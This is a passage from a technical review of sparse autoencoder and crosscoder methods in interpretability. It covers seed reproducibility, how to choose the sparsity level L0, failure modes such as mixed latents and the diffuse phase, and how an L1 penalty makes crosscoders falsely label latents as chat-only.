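Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable SAE by combining several runs. They pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often across runs, and trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million more tokens. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had similar benchmark scores. Some of the chosen latents became less reproducible during the extra training, which suggests that seed-specific directions can help reconstruction. The method also takes more compute than training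 a single SAE.

Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE itself in three steps. First, they used AbsTopK, which keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. Second, they added a penalty that discourages similar directions among latents that are likely to be active together, because if two active latents had the same direction, any split of the activation between them would give the same output. Third, they replaced the single-pass encoder with one that refines the latent values five times.

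On synthetic data, the full method was nearly perfect. Matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.999, compared with 0.61 for TopK. This test put TopK at a disadvantage, since the synthetic features had both positive and negative values and the SAE had only one latent per feature. The results on Pythia-160M were quite different:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average decoder cosine | Overlap of active latents |
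| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of matched latents that both SAEs activate on an input, divided by the number that either activates. AbsTopK alone gave the most consistent results. The full method had the best reconstruction but was slightly less consistent than ordinary TopK, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimizing the full method. On DINOv2, adding the penalty did raise the overlap, from 0.52 to 0.59, but the five-step encoder again lowered it.

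In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) removed the encoder. For each input, their method searches for the best sparse activations under the current dictionary. It then readjusts the active ones without the L1 penalty, because that penalty makes them too small. Finally, it updates the dictionary. A further penalty keeps active latents from becoming near-duplicates.

They compared it with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. Its average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.84, and its average correlation between matched activations was 0.78. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAEs, and 1.9% and 13.3% above the best SAE on each measure, so the main improvement was in the activations. With the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training took about ten times as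 long per token as for TopK, and encoding about 22 times as long. The method hasn't been shown to work on models with billions of parameters.

One of their control experiments shows how a consistency score can mislead. Removing the penalty on near-duplicates raised the average decoder cosine on Pythia-160M from 0.81 to 0.84, but 3,191 of the 12,288 latents were then duplicates. Repeating the same easy directions raises agreement while making the dictionary less useful, so a consistency score should come with a count of duplicates.

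On synthetic data, Choi and colleagues found that dictionaries that agreed more across seeds tended to be closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. They caution that agreement alone doesn't establish that a dictionary is correct, and an L0 that is too low can make every run learn features that differ from the true ones.

### Estimating stability from a single run

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether one run is enough to identify the stable latents. A simple classifier used six statistics, including how often a latent was active and how much the reconstruction worsened without it. At k = 64, it separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Activation frequency alone reached 0.61, so it only weakly predicts whether a particular latent will recur,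 even though frequently active latents are more consistent on average.

The best single statistic was crowding, which scored 0.82. Crowding is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues found that crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, though they had expected isolated latents to be the most stable.

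A crowded latent might simply have more chances to match something nearby, so they compared activations on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched latents and 0.03 or less between a latent and its second-best match. They also rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine similarity of 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents had the closest matches.

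The reported accuracy may be somewhat too high, because the classifier's data excluded the latents that are probably hardest to classify, those that matched in only one of the two other runs. All the runs also used the same data order, which makes matches more likely.

A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M as one trained on that model's own latents. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until the statistics were rescaled for that model, which raised its score to 0.77. A classifier fitted to SAEs at 50 million training tokens reached only 0.70 when applied to SAEs at 1 billion, so it needs examples from SAEs with a similar amount of training.

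## The sparsity setting: dictionaries that settle on wrong features

Training longer and retraining with new seeds are convergence checks that leave the sparsity setting unchanged. If that setting is wrong, every run can settle on wrong features, and neither check is likely to detect the problem.

Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off, because a higher L0 improves reconstruction while a lower one gives shorter codes that are easier to read. They often train SAEs at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest curve. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* presents its results this way. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAEs to correct for misleading influences in text data and tests values of k from 8 to 64. A smaller k generally reduced the estimation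 error, while a larger one improved coverage. The paper suggests that practitioners set k according to the measure they care about most.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, or at least a correct range, because it affects which features the SAE learns. If L0 is too low, the latents mix features that tend to occur together.

### Why a mixed latent reconstructs better

Suppose a network has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. Both occur together on 40% of inputs, each occurs alone on 20%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. An average of 1.2 features are active per input. A TopK SAE with tied weights and two latents has k = 1, which is slightly too low. The table compares the correct dictionary with one whose first latent has turned toward the second feature.

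| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Squared error, (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First feature only | 20% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Second feature only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.09 |

With k = 1, the correct dictionary has to leave out one feature when both are present. The mixed latent captures most of both, which more than offsets its error when the first feature appears alone. With k = 2, the correct dictionary has no error and the mixed one has an average error of 0.43, so training favors the correct one instead.

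Training can move gradually from one dictionary to the other. If the first latent turns slightly, to the direction of (1, 0.1), the error on inputs with both features falls from 1 to 0.80, while the error on inputs with only the first feature rises from 0 to 0.01. For small turns, the decrease in error is proportional to the size of the turn, and the increase is proportional to its square. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this reasoning to prove that training won't settle on the correct dictionary when L0 is too low.

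Their proof applies to ordinary TopK whenever some inputs have more than k active features, even if L0 is not below the true average. For example, with five independent features that are each present 40% of the time, the average is 2, but about 32% of inputs have three or more, so the proof implies that k = 2 would still favor mixing. The experiments avoid this problem by using BatchTopK, which can give more latents to inputs with more active features.

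The proof also covers only SAEs without biases, and it implies that a latent will pick up a positive component of any feature it crowds out, correlated or not. In the five-feature toy model, however, the trained SAEs' latents mixed features only when those features were correlated, and a negative correlation produced a negative component. The decoder bias probably explains the difference. It can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input, so adding that feature to a latent helps only if the latent predicts when the feature is stronger or weaker than average.

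Negative components could be a particular problem in language models, where most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect such mixtures help explain why steering with SAEs has been disappointing, since forcing the latent on would push the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

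### Toy results with 50 features

Their larger toy model has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. The one at 18 mixed features in some latents but still had many correct ones, while mixing affected every latent in the one at 5.

An SAE built from the true features and limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. A plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the incorrect one. Such plots can measure how well an SAE compresses activations, but at a low L0 they don't show which SAE has better features.

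Correcting L0 partway through training helped only when it started too high. In one run, L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and the SAE ended with the correct features. In another, L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, and many latents were still wrong at the end. The second SAE had only 5,000 more steps at the correct value, so longer training might have repaired more of them. It still seems safer to approach the correct L0 from above. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe does something like this by raising the sparsity penalty from zero.

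### Finding a suitable L0

For a real language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder directions, because latents that contain parts of the same features should be more similar to one another. Their measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j

If every latent combines its own direction with a component of 0.3 from one shared feature, each pair has a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Without the shared component, the cosine would be zero. In the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

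Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested c_dec on BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They also used sparse probing, which trains a classifier to recognize a labeled concept from only a few latents. On both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. This conclusion extrapolates from a few layers of two fairly small models, and the best L0 could be different for other layers or models.

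c_dec is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve's lowest point lay within a long, nearly flat stretch. Probing performance peaked at the "elbow" where the curve starts to rise, which a researcher has to judge by eye. At layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. An L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, probably because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec alongside other tests and consider it most useful where there are no labeled concepts, as in models of biology or chemistry.

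An average over all pairs can also miss local mixing. Suppose each of 32,768 latents has a cosine of 0.3 with ten others and is otherwise unaffected. This adds less than 0.0001 to c_dec, while random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions already average about 0.017. The measure mainly detects components that much of the dictionary shares, which is the case its mathematical justification assumes. It also ignores the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), the reproduction of the toy models, found latents with nearly perfect decoder directions that never activated for their features.

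### The correct L0 depends on width

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. So a narrower SAE needs a lower L0. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents contained parts of the features that the SAE had too few latents to represent.

*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, shows this on a larger scale. It uses 16,384 synthetic features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and SAEs with 4,096 latents. The researchers chose an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most SAE types. Across values from 15 to 45, a higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but activate more often when the features were absent. The best average F1 score in that range was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on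 the labeled activations.

The benchmark also shows why reconstruction is a poor guide to these problems. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1 scores, which is consistent with latents mixing features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about narrow SAEs. They assume that a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features. They prove that, under further conditions on the data and the dictionary, a small dictionary with nearly the lowest possible loss approximately recovers the most common features, and that larger ones recover more. The theorem requires k to equal the largest number of features an input can contain, although their simulations suggest some flexibility.

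The tests of the theory used two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. This is good evidence that many directions don't depend on the SAE's width. It doesn't show that the directions are correct, since correlated features in the data could push SAEs of every size toward similar mixtures.

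### Nearly perfect reconstruction without the true features

A different failure occurs when the code is far too dense. This happened in Plascencia's experiment with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, where none of the 200 SAEs recovered the full set. The experiment used ten combinations of settings, including five penalty strengths for SAEs with 256 latents. The table gives the results for data with an average of about six active features per input.

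| L1 penalty | Typical best cosine with a true feature | Features matched at 0.90 or above | Average number of active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2 of 256 | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 10 of 256 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15 of 256 | 78 |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23 of 256 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0 of 256 | 122 |

Random directions would typically have a best cosine of about 0.34, so the SAEs had learned something about the features. But across all ten combinations, their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Plascencia calls this pattern of good reconstruction, poor alignment and dense codes the diffuse phase.

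Reconstruction could be nearly perfect with the wrong directions because so many latents were active at once. The activations have only 64 dimensions, and in every combination more than 64 latents were active on average. With that many, an SAE can rebuild inputs from almost any well-spread set of directions. The count includes any activation above 0.00000001, so some of these latents may have contributed almost nothing.

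The strongest penalty increased the number of active latents instead of reducing it and also lowered the alignment, perhaps because it mainly shrank the activations. Chaudhry and colleagues found a related problem with plain L1 training, which needed large penalties to suppress correlated features, and these penalties reduced activations by up to about 25%.

Correlation between features can't fully explain the diffuse phase, because SAEs trained on fully independent features also failed. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped more than most changes. At a penalty of 0.001, it raised the typical cosine from 0.57 to 0.71, but the share of features with their own closely matching latent rose only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

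### Which convergence checks would have passed

The loss had nearly leveled off in all 200 runs. Over the last 4,000 updates, it typically changed by less than 0.1%, and by at most 1.5%. Runs with different starting weights had final losses that agreed to three decimal places, and their alignment with the true features was similar. Doubling the training length made almost no difference in the one combination where Plascencia tried it. A researcher who relied on these checks would have concluded that training had converged.

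Comparing the dictionaries with each other might have shown that something was wrong. Plascencia reports how closely each run matched the true features, but not how closely the runs matched each other. Two SAEs can both have a typical cosine of 0.6 with the true features even if their learned features point in quite different directions. Agreement in loss and average scores is a weaker check than the feature reproducibility tests in the last section, and it's unclear whether these SAEs would have passed those tests.

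Batch size doesn't explain the failure. The original runs computed each update from all 262,144 training samples, which is unusual. When Plascencia used random batches of 4,096 instead, the best combination reached a typical cosine of 0.74 within about 60,000 updates and then stopped improving. Another 3,300 small-batch runs covered all 165 planned combinations and again produced no full recovery. Full recovery was possible in only 2,200 of those runs, because the other third had 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features.

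The upper bound of about 1.5% on the chance of recovery comes from the original 200 runs. If each run had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the probability of 200 failures would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that all ten combinations had the same chance. For any single combination, with 20 runs, the bound is 14%. All the runs also used the same random set of true features, so neither bound applies to other dictionaries.

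The result applies to plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on data with four times as many features as dimensions and usually six to eight features active at once. Plascencia didn't test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, so the result doesn't show that they would fail here. Nor does it show that L1 training always fails. When the strength of features varied more in *SynthSAEBench*, L1 SAEs matched the true directions better than any other type. That experiment adjusted the penalty during training to reach a chosen L0 of at most 45 in 768 dimensions, so its codes were never as dense as Plascencia's.

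A useful next test would be to start training an SAE from the true dictionary, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did. If the SAE moved away from that dictionary, the objective or the single-layer encoder would be the cause. If it stayed, the problem would be that training from random weights doesn't find the correct dictionary.

### Larger k and paraphrased text

Raising k is a natural remedy for SAEs that are too sparse, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that it can lower sensitivity, the chance that a latent active on one text is still active on a paraphrase of it. Sensitivity measures how reliably one trained SAE responds to a meaning. It doesn't compare seeds or check whether the latent matches a true feature.

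The experiment used TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with three widths, three values of k, and three seeds for each combination. The decline was concentrated in rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

| Setting | Values | Average sensitivity of rare latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Number of latents | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

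Width made little difference to sensitivity, while a larger k clearly reduced it. A larger k also improved reconstruction. In the widest SAEs, the squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128.

Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the cutoff between the last latent TopK keeps and the first it drops. With a larger k, values near the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Among the latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. A public JumpReLU SAE showed the same pattern around its learned thresholds, with the rate falling from 62% for the closest latents to 1.5% for the farthest above.

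The experiment has important limits. The SAEs learned from single-token activations, but the sensitivity test used activations averaged over a whole text. The "rare" group also changes with k, so the experiment doesn't compare the same latents across settings. In an SAE with 12,288 latents, the average latent is active on at most 0.26% of inputs at k = 32, which is below the range for rare latents, and on up to 1% at k = 128, which is inside it. Some latents may also detect particular words, and these should turn off when a paraphrase replaces those words.

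More training data didn't improve sensitivity. For the widest SAEs at k = 128, sensitivity fell from 0.79 with 200,000 tokens to 0.75 with 1 million and 0.59 with 10 million. A penalty that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase raised sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.56 on new texts, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but it had little effect on Gemma-2-9B.

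These findings are compatible with the argument that many SAEs have too low an L0. A latent that mixes two features can respond very reliably to paraphrases, and a latent with the correct direction can have activations close to the cutoff. The extra latents at a high k may also be more likely to activate when their feature is absent, as they were in *SynthSAEBench*. Raising k can reduce mixing while making individual activations less dependable, so the better setting depends partly on whether the researcher wants to study directions or detect concepts.

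### What a sweep over sparsity can reveal

Training for longer or from a new seed still optimizes the dictionary for the same sparsity setting. Changing L0 can change which dictionary is best, so training at several L0 values can reveal latents that exist only because of the setting. In the five-feature toy model, mixing increased steadily as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. A latent that mixes features should therefore change direction as L0 changes, while a latent for one feature should keep nearly the same direction over some range of L0.

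Researchers can test whether latents depend on the sparsity setting by matching them between SAEs with neighboring L0 values but the same width and data. Latents also change from seed to seed, so this comparison needs at least two seeds at each L0 to show how much change comes from the seed alone. If a claim depends on one latent, researchers should check whether that latent keeps its direction and its effect on the network as L0 changes. They should also record dead latents, which can be enough on their own to make an SAE with a very low L0 perform badly.

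In the 50-feature toy model, JumpReLU SAEs had an L0 close to the true value across a wide range of penalties. A similar plateau in a sweep on a real model would suggest a natural setting, though it wouldn't prove the setting correct. Under a strong sparsity penalty, representing a family of related features by one shared direction can also give a lower training loss. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates where this begins in a simple model.

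A sweep can only find the best of the settings it includes. Plascencia's five penalties covered a hundredfold range and one was clearly best, but the dictionary trained with it still recovered almost none of the features. On a real network, we couldn't compute cosines with the true features, and reconstruction would look excellent at every penalty. The only warning left would be an L0 higher than the number of dimensions.

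Sweeps also take a lot of compute. *AdaptiveK* (2025) offers a way to avoid them by estimating how complex each input is and setting k accordingly, between a minimum and a maximum, in a single training run. This may suit inputs that contain different numbers of features. But the researcher still has to choose the minimum and maximum, and one run can't show whether the latents would change if both were higher.

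## Crosscoders: chat-only features created by the training loss

The form of a sparsity penalty can matter as much as its strength. A crosscoder trains one set of latents on two models, and researchers use it to study what chat training added to a language model. With an L1 penalty, a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B labeled 3,176 latents as unique to the chat model, but about two-thirds of them were also present in the original model.

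### How a crosscoder compares two models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers train it further to make a chat model that answers users. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as a way to compare such models. Each latent j has a single activation f_j, which the encoder computes from both models' activations on the same text, but it has a separate decoder direction for each model:

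ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ × Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The last term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent has nothing to reconstruct in the base model, so training should shrink its base decoder to zero. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The decoder lengths formed three clear clusters. One contained shared latents, and the other two each contained between four and five thousand latents specific to one model. But most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

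Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined whether these labels are correct. They score each latent by the relative lengths of its decoders:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0.5 when the two decoders are equally long and 1 when the base decoder is zero. A latent counts as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, so its base decoder is at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder. Latents with Δ from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared, and those with Δ up to 0.1 count as base-only.

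A concept that the base model lacks should produce a short base decoder, but a short base decoder doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can remove the base decoder of a feature that both models have.

### Complete Shrinkage

In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty for writing a weak feature to the base model outweighs the improvement in reconstruction. Suppose both models represent a feature in the same direction, with strength 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and λ is 2. If the latent writes the feature with strength u to the chat model and v to the base model, the two parts of the loss are

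chat: (3 − u)² + 2u = 9 − 4u + u²

base: (1 − v)² + 2v = 1 + v²

The chat part is lowest at u = 2 and the base part at v = 0, so the base decoder is zero and Δ is 1. If the decoders were proportional to the feature's real strengths, Δ would be 0.83, which is below the cutoff. With this loss, the base decoder is zero for any feature whose strength in the base model is at most λ/2.

This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. A penalty on their combined length, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), would give u = 2.05 and v = 0.68 in the same example. Both strengths would be too low, but their ratio would still be 3 to 1. Lindsey and colleagues chose the separate sum for their experiments and suggested the combined length for cases where finding model-specific latents doesn't matter. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the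 combined length doesn't produce model-specific latents. The clean separation into three clusters therefore depends on which penalty the loss uses.

### Latent Decoupling

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared feature with separate latents for the two models. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and the same direction in both models but is present on slightly different inputs in each. It is present in both models on 30% of inputs, in only the chat model on 10%, and in only the base model on 10%.

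An accurate crosscoder would have three latents, one for each case. But two latents can also reconstruct every input perfectly if one writes to the chat model whenever the feature is present there and the other does the same for the base model. The table gives the penalties for both versions in units of λ.

| Feature present in | Share of inputs | Penalty, three latents | Penalty, two latents | Active, three latents | Active, two latents |
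| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models | 30% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both versions have the same L1 loss, but the two-latent version leaves a latent free for something else. Its latent for the chat model has no base decoder, so it counts as chat-only under the rule, even though the base model also has the feature on three-quarters of the inputs that activate that latent.

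BatchTopK should reduce both faults. A BatchTopK crosscoder multiplies each activation by the sum of the latent's decoder lengths and keeps the largest results across a batch. Training doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't push a useful base decoder to zero. BatchTopK also limits the number of active latents, and when both models have a feature, representing it with two latents uses more of that limit than one shared latent would.

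### The Latent Scaling test

Minder and colleagues designed Latent Scaling to check whether a supposedly chat-only latent is really absent from the base model. It asks how well the latent's chat decoder direction explains the base model's activations:

1. Run many inputs x_i through both models and record the latent's activation f_j on each. For Gemma, they used 50 million tokens.
2. Find the multiple of the latent's output that best fits the base model's activations: β_base = the β that minimizes Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − h_base(x_i)‖².
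3. Find β_chat in the same way, using the chat model's activations.
4. Divide the two: ν = β_base / β_chat.

A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. No further training is needed, because the best multiple has an exact formula. For a target vector y_i on each input, it is

β = Σ_i f_j(x_i) (d_j,chat · y_i) / (‖d_j,chat‖² × Σ_i f_j(x_i)²)

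To separate the two faults, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with different targets. The error ratio ν^ε uses the part of each model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without this latent. It is high under Complete Shrinkage, because no other latent reconstructs the feature for the base model. The reconstruction ratio ν^r uses the crosscoder's output for each model. It is high under Latent Decoupling, because other latents already reconstruct the feature for the base model. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific only if ν^ε is below 0.2 and ν^r is below 0.5.

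Both examples fail. In the shrinkage example, the latent's output has strength 2, while the unexplained feature has strength 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. The multiples are 0.5 and 1.5, so ν^ε is 0.33. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the feature on 30 of every 40 inputs that activate the latent and the chat reconstruction contains it on all 40, so ν^r is 0.75.

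Passing the test doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept, because the test measures only along the chat decoder's direction. If the base model represented the concept at right angles to that direction, the ratio could be zero. This is realistic, since Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose two decoders had very low or negative similarity.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

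Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, using a mixture of web text and chat conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
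| Latents with ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

Minder and colleagues count a ratio above 0.6 as a false chat-only label. 1,044 of the L1 latents pass this test, but many of them have intermediate ratios and only 201 are below 0.4, compared with 979 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK gave far fewer latents the chat-only label than L1 did, but it had more that really were specific to the chat model, including many that the 0.9 cutoff missed.

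The L1 crosscoder also gave direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in how the models use one concept. The pairs cover only a small part of the 2,132 false labels. In most of the other cases of decoupling, the base model's version of the concept was probably spread over several latents.

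The pattern held for other models, including some that developers had fine-tuned for medicine or reasoning instead of chat:

| Fine-tuned model | Apparently new latents, L1 | False, L1 | Apparently new latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
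| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The BatchTopK crosscoders in the last two rows produced no labels to check, so those rows don't show that BatchTopK labels are accurate after narrow fine-tuning. The medical crosscoder had 13 latents with ratios below 0.2, but the cutoff missed all of them.

False labels may also help explain why so many model-specific latents are hard to interpret. On Gemma, the L1 latents most affected by the two faults had the lowest automated interpretability scores. The BatchTopK latents showed no such trend, and several had clear meanings, such as a request for harmful instructions or a false statement by the user.

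Another explanation, from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, is that features compete for a limited number of latents. A shared latent improves the reconstruction of both models, so a model-specific one has to be active on more inputs to be equally useful, and it may end up combining unrelated concepts. In their L1 crosscoders, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. A similar gap appeared on synthetic data when latents were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. Both explanations could be right, since in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, the chat-only latents that were active most often also tended to have the highest error ratios.

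### Testing the labels on the chat model's behavior

If chat-only latents contain what chat training added, adding them to the base model's activations should make the base model behave more like the chat model. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding the chat decoder's output for a chosen set of latents to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

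They used 512 conversations to test the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher Δ reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of the response (tokens 2 to 10), while the other half reduced it by only 6%. For L1, the half with the higher Δ did about the same as the other half or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the better-ranked half nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

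The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned latents that matter for chat behavior, but ranking by Δ didn't pick them out. With all latents included, the two crosscoders did almost equally well, reducing the divergence by 78% near the start of responses and 59% over full responses. The BatchTopK result mainly supports using Δ to rank latents, since only 134 of the 3,176 latents in that test met the chat-only cutoff.

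Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it reconstructed. Even a correct list of chat-only latents is therefore an incomplete account of what chat training changed.

### Why longer training would not correct the labels

The training objective caused the false labels, so training for longer wouldn't correct them. Complete Shrinkage lowers the loss, as feature absorption does, and Latent Decoupling leaves the loss unchanged.

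The training record is consistent with the loss causing the false chat-only labels. On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explained 83.8% of the base model's variance after one pass through the data and 83.6% after a second pass with a slightly stronger penalty. Reconstruction had leveled off, but most of the chat-only labels were still false. Minder and colleagues don't report how many labels were false after each pass, so the argument that longer training wouldn't fix them is based mainly on the loss.

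Retraining with new seeds wouldn't reliably expose the problem either, because every run minimizes the same loss. Minder and colleagues also tested an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents that another group had trained on the same two models and layer. Only 265 of its latents were chat-only, but many of those showed the same faults.

Besides the change in penalty from L1, the BatchTopK crosscoder started with much longer decoder vectors (1.0 instead of 0.05) and had an auxiliary loss for dead latents. These differences could affect the exact counts, but they are unlikely to explain a pattern that follows from the L1 loss and appeared in all five pairs of models.

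### What BatchTopK crosscoders still get wrong

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders because an L1 penalty can make shared features look model-specific. But other work from 2026 shows that BatchTopK can miss real differences between models and doesn't guarantee correct labels.

The crosscoder misses differences between the models because it favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and so is chosen over a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling.

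This bias matters most when fine-tuning changes something small. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested crosscoders on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking. A BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 found a latent behind the quirk in only four or five of them (the paper gives both numbers), and one with k = 400 found it in four. Their own version, which reserves 80% of its latents for differences and adds a loss for predicting how the two models' activations differ, found one in all ten.

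Because this version is designed to find differences, Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each latent's decoder lengths stayed almost equal, with one model's share of the total between 0.492 and 0.506. The same control would be useful for L1 crosscoders, since any model-specific latent would be false. It could reveal Latent Decoupling, but not Complete Shrinkage, which occurs when a feature is stronger in one model than in the other.

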